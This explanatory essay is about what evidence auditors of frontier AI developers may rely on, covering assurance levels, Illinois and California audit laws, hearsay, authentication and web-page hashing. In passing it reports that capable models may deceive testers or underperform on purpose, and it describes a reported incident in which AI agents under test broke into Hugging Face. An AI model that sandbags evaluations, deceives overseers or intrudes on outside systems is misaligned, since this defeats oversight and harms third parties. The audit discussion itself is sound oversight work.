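# What Counts as Evidence When Auditing a Frontier AI Developer

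## What an audit of an AI developer is and what its evidence must do

An audit of an AI developer is an independent check of what the company says and does about its AI models. The auditor applies stated criteria and reports the findings in writing. Accountants have long done this for company finances, and laboratories for consumer products. The practice is new for advanced AI, and the first American state law that requires it will not apply until 2028.

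Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead goes by capability and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. The legal test looks easier to apply because it uses a numerical threshold, but the count of operations has to come from the developer's own records.

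Under the Illinois definition, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can study or evaluate the model does not count, so a company can give a model to testers for months without having deployed it.

A criterion is the commitment, legal duty or standard the auditor checks something against. Evidence is the material the auditor relies on, and it is admissible if the audit's rules allow a conclusion to rest on it. Its weight is how much it should affect that conclusion. A finding is the auditor's conclusion on one criterion, together with the evidence that supports it.

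### Audits, evaluations and investigations

People often say "audit" when they mean a model evaluation. In an evaluation, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They might measure, for instance, how well a model can find security holes in software. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit in their sense includes both and covers the company as well as the model.

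Auditors can use an evaluation result as one piece of evidence among others. But they can also conclude that an evaluation the company advertised never took place, or was run on a different version of the model, which testing the model can't reveal. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure evaluation results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. An auditor who cites a test score therefore has to report those settings too.

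An investigation also differs from an audit, because a prosecutor or regulator is looking for a breach of the law and can force people to hand over material. In November 2026 the state of California sued OpenAI; its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described 80 incidents that in his account showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a piece in an opinion newsletter, reported that it plans to issue civil investigative demands and compel testimony from executives. Auditors have no such powers. They see only what is public, what the company agrees to show them and what a statute obliges it to show them. An auditor who hears a rumour may never get the file behind it, which is one reason to be careful about what a finding may rest on.

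### One claim, from criterion to finding

Suppose a developer announces a new model and writes that outside experts tested it before release. What would it take to audit that sentence?

The auditor first needs a criterion. One option is whether the announcement is true. Another is the Illinois act, which requires a large frontier developer to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A third option is the company's own safety framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks, in which it may have promised outside testing in particular areas. The choice of criterion can affect the auditor's conclusion. If the company promised outside tests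 for both biological and cyber risk, and the outsiders looked only at cyber risk, the announcement is true but the company has broken its commitment.

Next the auditor checks each part of the sentence. "Outside" means that the testers were independent, and "experts" that they were competent. "Tested" should mean that they ran the model rather than just reviewed the company's own results. "This model" means the version that customers got, and "before release" means that the testing took place before the release date. Each part needs its own evidence, and one document rarely covers them all. The system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, may name the testers but not the version they tested. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in the abstract and sometimes leave out their names.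 In that case the auditor can establish little more than that the company made the claim.

"This model" is usually the hardest part to establish, because developers keep changing a model up to its release and afterwards, and outside testers often work on an early copy. An auditor would want identifiers for both the copy the testers used and the copy the company shipped, and an account of what changed in between.

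The finding then has to match what the evidence supports. The auditor might find that an outside organisation with relevant expertise tested a version of the model for three weeks before release, but that the evidence does not establish that this was the released version. This is less satisfying than "true" or "false", but readers learn which part of the claim to rely on, and the company learns what document would support the rest.

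### The public record and inside access

How well an auditor can check such a claim depends mostly on access. Some auditors have only public documents and the same access to the product as any customer. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI developers are of this type. These auditors can check whether a company published what it promised to publish, whether its statements conflict with each other, and whether the public product behaves as described. The company cannot delay or edit their work, because it has given them no special access that it could withdraw.

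Other auditors also see internal material. In October 2026, Anthropic announced what is probably the most extensive arrangement so far, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

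Inside access also creates problems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because auditors mainly need access to people. He also warned that auditors with a badge and a desk at the company make friends among the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

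Brundage and colleagues argue that public information is not enough on its own, though they accept that outside assessments have value. They write that it rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to judge whether the results generalise and whether the company softened or withheld bad ones. More disclosure would only partly solve this, since some details are rightly confidential and many need an expert to interpret them. They also expect the problem to get worse. Companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where the public cannot test them, and may publish less about risks to avoid helping criminals. As systems grow more complex, the final output will reveal less about how the system produced it, and more capable models may deceive their testers or underperform on purpose.

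Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out assessments of this kind, so they have a professional stake in the conclusion. The argument is still hard to refute. In the worked example, the public record would not normally show which copy of the model the testers had. An audit based on the public record can be sound if it limits its findings to what that record can prove, but some claims will then be marked "not established" however diligent the auditor is.

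### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such limits explicit. Each level expresses how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, given the access and effort behind it. The level does not grade the company, so an audit could in principle reach a high-assurance conclusion that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Each level includes the access offered by the levels below it. With "black-box" access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and "white-box" access gives a full view.

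| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
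| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision; internal safety communications | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves collusion; tampered hardware supply chains |
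| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost figures. The blind spots column is more useful to anyone reading an audit report.

The biggest practical step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts what the company says, so a manager's written statement that the outside testers had the final version would generally be enough. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and would build a statistical signature of the audited model to confirm that it matches the deployed one. The auditor can then catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but still assumes that the company is not actively lying. An AAL-3 auditor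 watches major release decisions as the company makes them. An AAL-4 auditor allows that the company may have forged the logs, a standard that Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control treaty verification.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's access inside Anthropic seems to go beyond AAL-1, but it excludes architecture details and so falls short of the full view that AAL-3 requires. An audit based only on the public record does not qualify for any level, because Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as requiring access to non-public information.

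### Who audits now, and under what rules

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. Outside organisations carry out audits under agreements with the companies. Anthropic works with METR and the consultancy Accenture. ITPro reported that OpenAI has signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a particular piece of work.

Illinois will be the first state to make audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026, and the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Each year, a large frontier developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not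 depend on the result. The section deals with catastrophic risk, so it doesn't cover many of the claims companies make about their products. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring auditors to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying.

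The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied, with any material deviations, their rationale and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest
- the methodology and "the nature of the information reviewed"
- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, which it may redact. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted text. Most readers will therefore have to judge how solid a finding is mainly from the description of the information reviewed.

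California passed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. The first, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The law expressly does not require developers to use one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

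The second law concerns audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct such an audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. The auditor's report must include documentation that demonstrates the basis of its results, and disclose any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access available. Auditors must keep the supporting documentation for at least ten years. That could be hard to reconcile with the rules in Illinois, where a developer may forbid an auditor to copy or keep its materials. Someone auditing the same company under both regimes would have to establish early what record of a document they may take away.

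At the federal level, AI developers have only promised to be audited. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. On 3 December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to White House wording quoted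 in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees should meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broad. OpenAI has already described its agreements with the four evaluators as supporting its commitments under the accord. Those evaluators may do excellent work, but a company could still meet the pledge without anyone checking each of its public claims.

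### What counts as evidence

SB 813, AB 1405 and the audit provisions of the Illinois act do not specify what evidence an auditor may rely on. They require the auditor to describe the information reviewed, or the gaps in it. The Illinois act also calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", and AB 1405 calls for "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist, so evidence rules from general auditing could apply through those standards. It is unsettled which standards would fit a frontier developer. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of this kind entails.

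So an audit has to set and publish its own rules of evidence. Six classes of material are the natural candidates, but an item from any class still has to pass the audit's tests for admission.

| Class of evidence | Typical items | What it could add to the claim about outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| Public communications | Announcements, policies, safety frameworks | The exact wording and date of the claim, and any earlier promise of outside tests |
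| Model and system cards | The card published with the model, and later revisions | Names of testers, areas tested, summary of results |
| Behaviour of the deployed model | The auditor's own recorded tests of the live product | Whether the product behaves as the testers reported |
| Cooperation with outside evaluators | Evaluators' reports, terms of access | Who tested which version, for how long and under what restrictions |
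| Incident records | Logs, incident reports, database entries | Failures that the tests caught or missed |
| Regulatory submissions and official records | Filings with state agencies, court documents | What the company stated about the tests under a legal duty |

Auditors also choose what evidence to exclude. None of the three state laws bars them from citing an anonymous tip or a leaked memo of unknown origin. An auditor who excludes such material, or uses it only to raise questions and not to support findings, has to defend that rule. The auditor should also set the rule before collecting any evidence, because someone who decides what counts after seeing the material can steer the finding either way, and readers of the report couldn't tell.

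## Four tests an item must pass before it is used

One such rule consists of four questions, which the auditor asks about every item in this order:

1. Is the item relevant to a written criterion?
2. Can the auditor attribute it to someone who answers for it?
3. Is it authentic, and is it the right version?
4. Can another person check it?

An item must pass all four tests to be admissible as support for a finding, and the auditor then decides how much weight it deserves. An item that fails may still serve as a lead, which prompts the auditor to ask a question or request a document. The auditor tests relevance first because there is no need to authenticate a document that has no bearing on the audit.

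### Where the tests come from

Each of the four tests builds on rules that auditors already follow, though none of the main auditing standards contains them as a set. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries use International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), which national regulators issue in their own versions, such as IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023)* and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)*. Auditors of American government programmes use *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The 2024 revision covers performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. A performance audit examines how well a programme works or whether it follows its rules, so it is closer to an AI audit than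 a financial audit is.

All of these standards separate the quantity of evidence, which they call sufficiency, from its quality, which they call appropriateness. The PCAOB defines appropriateness as relevance plus reliability. GAO's evidence chapter, *Requirements*, adds validity, meaning that the evidence must be a meaningful basis for measuring the thing in question. A general-knowledge quiz might give a model the same score every time, and so be reliable, without being a valid measure of whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Both bodies warn that quantity does not make up for poor quality, so ten news stories that repeat one press release are worth no more as evidence than the press release itself.

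GAO tells auditors not to support findings with evidence they judge insufficient or inappropriate, which is close to a rule of exclusion. But it also treats quality as a continuum, and an auditor can sometimes rely on imperfect evidence by describing its limits in the report. Four pass-or-fail tests are stricter. The argument for strictness is that regulators inspect the work of accountants who use their judgement, while AI auditors have no comparable inspector. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating one, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Until it exists, readers will find it easier to check whether an auditor followed a fixed rule than whether the auditor's judgement was sound. The drawback of a fixed rule is that the auditor will sometimes set aside an item that is probably genuine.

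United States federal courts have their own tests, set out in the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee print, 2025). These rules do not bind auditors, but they are useful for comparison because judges and lawyers have had to settle many of the same questions.

### Relevance to a written criterion

Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable and the fact matters to the case. Almost anything about a company's safety work would pass this test. An audit needs a narrower one, in which the auditor writes down the criterion, which part of it the item bears on, and how the item bears on that part.

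The claim in the worked example is that outside experts tested a new model before release. A contract between the developer and a testing firm, signed two months before release, passes for the parts of the claim it bears on, which are whether the testers were outsiders and roughly when they worked. It fails on the question of which version they tested, unless the contract names one. An interview in which the chief executive talks about how seriously the company takes safety fails for every part of the claim.

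According to the PCAOB, relevance depends partly on timing and level of detail. A log from March can't show what testers did in May, and an average score across five models can't show how one of them performed. IAASA adds the direction of the test. In its bookkeeping example, an auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts can start from the debts in its books, but one who suspects that some were left out has to start elsewhere, such as from unpaid invoices. Similarly, an auditor can check each entry in a developer's published list of incidents against internal records, but to find missing incidents, the auditor has to start from user complaints or system logs and check whether the incidents found there are on the list.

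A policy is relevant to what staff should do, and a common mistake is to treat it as evidence of what they did. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts internal material into structural information such as safety policies, procedural information such as control designs, operational information such as incident records, and technical information such as logs. Of these, only the operational and technical information is likely to show what staff did.

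The criterion should also state in advance what happens when evidence is missing. Cen and Alur's *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing* treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the tester keeps a starting assumption until the evidence against it is strong enough. Gaps in the evidence therefore favour the company if the auditor starts by assuming that it complied, whereas the company has to fill them if the auditor starts by assuming that it did not. Either assumption can be reasonable, as long as the auditor chooses it before collecting evidence.

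### Attribution to someone who answers for it

An item passes this test if the auditor can name the person or organisation behind it and put questions to them. An announcement on the developer's website passes, as does an evaluation report with named authors. A recorded test of the live product also passes, because the auditor who ran it answers for the recording. A post from a pseudonymous account fails, and so does a news story's "person familiar with the matter", because the auditor can't question the source or find out what information they had access to.

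The auditor also has to ask what the source can vouch for. IAASA points out that even an independent source may be unreliable if it is not knowledgeable. A press officer can vouch for the wording of an announcement but probably not for which software the testers received.

It can be difficult to decide whether an employee's statement also counts as the company's. Suppose an engineer writes on social media, under her own name, that outside testers had only four days with the model. The auditor can attribute the statement to her, but not necessarily to the company. Federal courts treat an employee's statement as the employer's if it concerns a matter within the scope of the job and the employee made it while still employed. Courts must consider the statement itself as evidence of that relationship, but it is not enough on its own. An auditor can likewise look for separate evidence that the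 engineer worked on the evaluation, such as a staff page or the system card's list of contributors. If she worked in sales, the auditor would attribute the post only to her and treat it as a reason to ask the evaluation team.

### Authenticity and the right version

Authentication means showing that an item is what the auditor takes it to be, that it comes from the stated source and that nobody has altered it. In court, the side that offers an item needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is genuine. The federal rules give examples of what will do, and most have an equivalent in an audit:

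- A witness with knowledge confirms the item: the developer's lawyer writes that the company issued the document.
- An expert compares it with a genuine specimen: the auditor compares a PDF with the copy on the developer's website.
- Its contents and circumstances are distinctive: the project names and dates match other records.
- Someone describes the system that produced it and shows that the system gives accurate results: an engineer explains how the company generates its logs.

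Courts also accept some items without outside proof that they are genuine. Rule 902 covers sealed and signed public documents, and business records certified by the person who keeps them. Since 2017 it has also covered electronic records if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate records, or that a copy matches the original according to a "process of digital identification", which usually means a hash (explained below). An auditor could ask the engineer who runs the logging system for a similar signed statement. It would help establish that the logs are genuine, but not that what someone typed into them is true. Courts have not settled how to treat machine output. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence and recommended no action on it for the time being.

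The PCAOB does not expect financial auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, and requires extra work only when something suggests that a document may be false or secretly modified. The IAASB, the international standard-setter, has proposed tightening its rules. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that auditors would have to "evaluate" the reliability of information, where they now only "consider" it, and would weigh authenticity along with accuracy, completeness, absence of bias and credibility. They would still not need to consider the authenticity of every document. Comments on the IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) close on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027.

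An auditor can authenticate every item when relying on forty public documents, but this is impractical with a million lines of logs. The PCAOB lets auditors test a company's controls over its information instead of the information itself. An AI auditor could likewise check who can edit the logs and whether the system records each edit, then trace a sample of entries back to the events they record.

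Documents that reach the auditor through the company need particular care, such as a PDF of the outside testers' report that the developer emails to the auditor. Under a paragraph that the PCAOB added to *AS 1105*, a financial auditor who receives such a file must learn where the company got it and how the company stored and processed it. The auditor must also test either whether the company changed the file or the company's controls over such files. The requirement applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). In an AI audit, the quickest check is usually to ask the testers for their own copy and compare the two.

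An authentic document can still be the wrong version. If the criterion is the safety framework that applied when the model was released, a later version fails the test. The auditor has to match the version of the document, the version of the model it describes, and the date that matters for the criterion. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. An auditor can do that only with a record of which version each item describes.

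### Checking by another person

GAO's definition of reliability includes being "verifiable or supported", and GAO asks for enough evidence to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. An item passes this test if someone outside the audit team could obtain it or a faithful copy and see how it supports the finding. An auditor's memory of a slide shown in a meeting fails, as does a product demonstration that nobody recorded.

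For confidential material, the other person needs to be someone with the same access, such as a second auditor or a regulator. The auditor records the document's title, date and location, who showed it and who read it. This record matters most where the developer forbids copying, as the Illinois act allows. In that case, the auditor can ask to compute a hash of the file on the developer's computer and take away only the hash, so a later reviewer can confirm that the developer has produced the same file.

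IAASA notes that some electronic information can't be retrieved after a certain period, and that auditors may have to ask the company to keep it. In an AI audit, they should ask in the first week, before routine deletion removes the logs from the testing period.

The auditor should also keep a list of rejected items, with the test each one failed. In a jury trial, the judge tries to keep inadmissible evidence from the jury. An audit team usually screens the evidence and writes the findings itself, so the writers have already read the material they excluded. A large team could give the screening to someone who doesn't draft findings. For a small team, the list at least lets a reader ask whether the auditor applied the tests evenly.

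### Why outside, direct and original evidence ranks higher

Some items that pass deserve more weight than others, and the standards rank them in broadly similar ways. The company has an interest in the result, so a knowledgeable outside source ranks above an internal one. Every retelling can introduce an error, so the auditor's direct observation ranks above someone else's report. Copying and conversion can lose or change content, so an original ranks above a copy. IAASA also ranks written evidence above oral evidence, and GAO prefers testimony from people who can speak freely.

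| Usually stronger | Usually weaker | Example in an AI audit | What can reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable outside source | The company | The testers' own report, against the developer's summary of it | The outsider saw only what the company selected |
| The auditor's observation | Someone else's account | A recorded test of the product, against an engineer's description | People or systems behave differently under observation |
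| Original | Copy or conversion | The web page file, against a screenshot | The original is damaged and someone made the copy under good controls |
| Record made at the time | Later recollection | Minutes of the release meeting, against an interview | The minutes leave out the disagreement |
| Witness who can speak freely | Witness who may feel intimidated | A private interview, against one with a manager present | The free speaker has a grudge or no first-hand knowledge |

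These are generalisations, as the PCAOB and IAASA both say, and they can conflict. For example, a newspaper article and the developer's own access log might both indicate which version the testers had. The article comes from outside the company but is indirect, while the log comes from inside but is an original record of the event. If the company's controls are sound, the log is clearly better evidence. This conflict comes up often with frontier developers, because much of the knowledge exists only inside the company and outsiders repeat what the company has told them.

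An item from outside the company ranks higher but must still pass the tests, because even a real outsider may depend on the company. Payment and contracts can give a developer influence over its evaluators, and IAASA lists the company's ability to influence a source among the things to consider. The PCAOB tells auditors to assess how any restrictions or disclaimers affect a third party's evidence. Its guidance *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* requires auditors to evaluate outside information whether or not the company has used it too.

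### What a company's own words can prove

Suppose the developer's system card reads: "Outside testers found two ways around our safeguards. We fixed both before release. We will repeat the tests every six months." The passage contains an admission, a favourable claim and a promise, which differ greatly as evidence even though they come from the same source.

The promise is the simplest item to prove. Publishing the words created the commitment, so the auditor needs only an authentic copy to show that the company made it. The federal rules define hearsay as a statement made outside the current hearing that someone offers to prove that what it asserts is true. The promise would not be hearsay in a courtroom, because the auditor is not using it to prove that any tests took place.

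The admission is strong evidence that the testers found the two weaknesses. Federal courts follow similar reasoning when a witness is unavailable. They may admit an earlier statement so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A separate rule, on an opposing party's statements, goes further and lets one side in a case use the other side's own statements against it, even if they seemed harmless at the time. A company can't use this rule to introduce its own press release in its favour. The usual justification is fairness, since a party can hardly object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself, and it can still explain what it meant. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended the wider rule that contains this provision, with effect from 1 December 2026, but changed only the part on witnesses' earlier inconsistent statements.

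"We fixed both" is weak evidence that the fixes worked, because a company might write it even if they had failed. The strength of a statement as evidence depends on how much more likely the company is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of companies with working fixes would announce them, and so would 60% of companies whose fixes had failed. The ratio is about 1.6, so an auditor who started at even odds would now be about 61% confident that the fixes worked. If 40% of companies with such weaknesses would disclose them, and only 1% of companies without them would invent them, the ratio is 40. An auditor who started at even odds would then be about 98% confident that the disclosed weaknesses were real.

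To rely on the favourable claim, the auditor needs further evidence, such as the record of a retest. A second statement from the same company, even a signed one, is not enough. The PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company produces, or the controls over it. It also does not accept questioning staff as enough, on its own, to show that a control works.

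When a developer says something that sounds like an admission, the auditor should ask whether the statement was likely to harm the company. A developer that announces that its new model is alarmingly good at breaking into computers is describing a danger, but it is also advertising the model. Refusals can also be evidence. The FRC treats management's refusal to provide a requested statement as audit evidence. If the developer won't confirm in writing which version the testers had, the auditor can report the refusal, though it does not prove that the testers had the wrong one.

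### Preserving a web page

Much of what developers publish is on web pages that they can change at any time. An auditor therefore has to save each page on first use. Suppose that on 3 March a developer posts a page about a new model, with the sentence "Outside experts tested the released model for three weeks." The auditor records the following:

| Item | What the auditor records |
|---|---|
| Address | The full web address, including any region or language setting |
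| Capture time | 3 March, 14:05, in Coordinated Universal Time, and who made the capture |
| Archived copy | The page file as the server sent it, an image of the page as it appeared, and a copy at an independent web archive |
| Hash | The SHA-256 hash of each saved file and of the page's plain text |
| Model version | The exact model name and version on the page, and the identifier that the live product returned that day |

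A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. The hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25.

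On 20 March the auditor captures the page again, and the hash of the plain text no longer matches. Comparing the two captures line by line, the auditor finds that "the released model" has become "an early version of the model". The page still has its original date and no note of a correction. The auditor can now show that the developer published both sentences and changed the wording without notice, but not why. Someone may have spotted an honest mistake, so the auditor asks. The later wording is also an admission about the version the testers had, so it deserves more weight on that point than the original claim did.

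Hashing the plain text separately avoids false alarms. Many pages include advertisements or session codes that change on every visit, so the hash of the whole file can differ even when nobody has edited the text. The auditor has to extract the text with the same tool each time, because a different tool may change the hash.

A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. It does not prove that the content is true, who wrote it, or that every visitor saw the same page. It also does not prove when the auditor saved the file, or that the auditor didn't alter it before calculating the hash. An independent archive helps with those last two problems because it makes its own copy and records the time. Archives miss some pages, so a timestamping service that signs the hash on the day the file is saved is a useful backup. The service can confirm that the file existed by then, but not that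 it came from the developer's website.

The choice of hash method also matters, because researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash for both MD5 and SHA-1, two older methods. Neither is safe against someone who wants to substitute a file. Nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256. Recording a second hash from a differently designed method, such as SHA3-256, takes almost no extra work and protects the record if someone later breaks either method.

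A matching page hash also does not show that the model is unchanged, because a developer can move the product name to a newer model without editing the page. The record therefore includes the identifier that the live product returned. That identifier is only the company's label for the model, so an auditor who wanted to confirm that the model itself had not changed would need a hash of its stored parameters, which requires inside access.

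## Why hearsay, anonymous claims and unauthenticated documents are excluded

Much of what outsiders know about the inside of AI companies comes from leaks, unnamed sources and second-hand accounts, and some of it was true and important. A strict auditor still treats such material only as a lead, because its source is unnamed, its authenticity is unproven, or another person cannot check it.

### Hearsay

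Courts define hearsay so broadly that an auditor who applied their definition literally would have to exclude most documents. Auditors therefore exclude an account as hearsay only if it comes from someone who did not witness the event and is offered as proof that the event happened. An auditor can accept a signed report by outside testers, because the testers ran the model themselves and the auditor can question them.

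Suppose a product manager tells the auditor that, according to an engineer, the outside testers had only four days with the model. The auditor can name and question the product manager, but the product manager doesn't know which four days or which version the testers had. Her account fails the attribution test because she can't vouch for the fact. The auditor can fix this by talking to the engineer.

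Published hearsay is often relayed several times. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about the break-in from twenty House Democrats to OpenAI. The lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. They cited the *New York Times* for the executives' reply that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. An auditor who starts from Constantin's article is reading a reporter's account of a letter that cites another newspaper's account of a conversation. The signatories had no first-hand knowledge to add, even though twenty signatures make the claim look stronger.

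The same words can be hearsay for one purpose and good evidence for another. If the auditor obtained the email in which the two employees warned executives, it would prove that the executives had received a warning, even if the employees were mistaken. To prove that the monitoring was poor, the auditor would need the monitoring records.

### Anonymous claims and confidential sources

Even the auditor doesn't know who made an anonymous claim. The writer may have worked on the model or only heard gossip in another department, and may have a grudge or a financial interest in embarrassing the company. The auditor also can't tell whether five anonymous posts come from five people or from one, so apparent corroboration may be worthless. And the company can't easily rebut an accusation that gives no date, place or names.

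A confidential source differs from an anonymous one because the auditor knows who the person is but keeps the name out of the report. The auditor can confirm that the person worked there, ask what they saw themselves, and follow up with more questions, so the source can pass the attribution test. For someone else to check the account, the source must agree from the start that a second auditor or a regulator may learn the name. If the source refuses, the auditor can use the account only as a lead. Even when the account is admitted as evidence, it deserves less weight than one from a named source, because the company has less chance to answer it.

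A reporter usually knows who an unnamed source is, but the auditor doesn't and can't repeat whatever checks the reporter made. A story in a good newspaper is still a better lead than a random post.

Auditors should be careful about promising sources confidentiality. In a team of four, the details of an account may identify the source even without a name. A court might also order an auditor to hand over notes. The Illinois General Assembly exempted audit notes and work papers held by the state's emergency management agency or attorney general from public-records requests, but that exemption does not protect them from a court order.

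### Documents of unknown origin

A leaked memo fails the authenticity test if nobody can show where it came from or that it is unaltered. A language model can write a convincing internal memo in seconds, and a forger can take real names and projects from public pages, so a memo's plausibility is weak evidence that it is authentic.

Genuine documents can also mislead, and this may be a more common problem than outright forgery. A document can have one changed paragraph, be a draft that nobody adopted, or lack the page that qualifies the rest. Whoever leaked it also chose what to leave out. If an auditor accepted memos of unknown origin, a company could rebut a forged one only by proving that nobody there had written it, which might mean opening its entire archive.

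### Strict exclusion is a choice

Other fact-finding bodies are less strict. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Richardson v. Perales* (1971). Pedro Perales claimed disability benefits for a back injury. He and his doctor, who considered him totally and permanently disabled, testified at the hearing. The government relied on written reports by doctors who had examined Perales but did not appear. The hearing examiner denied the claim. A federal appeals court held that the reports could not be enough when Perales objected to them and live medical witnesses contradicted them.

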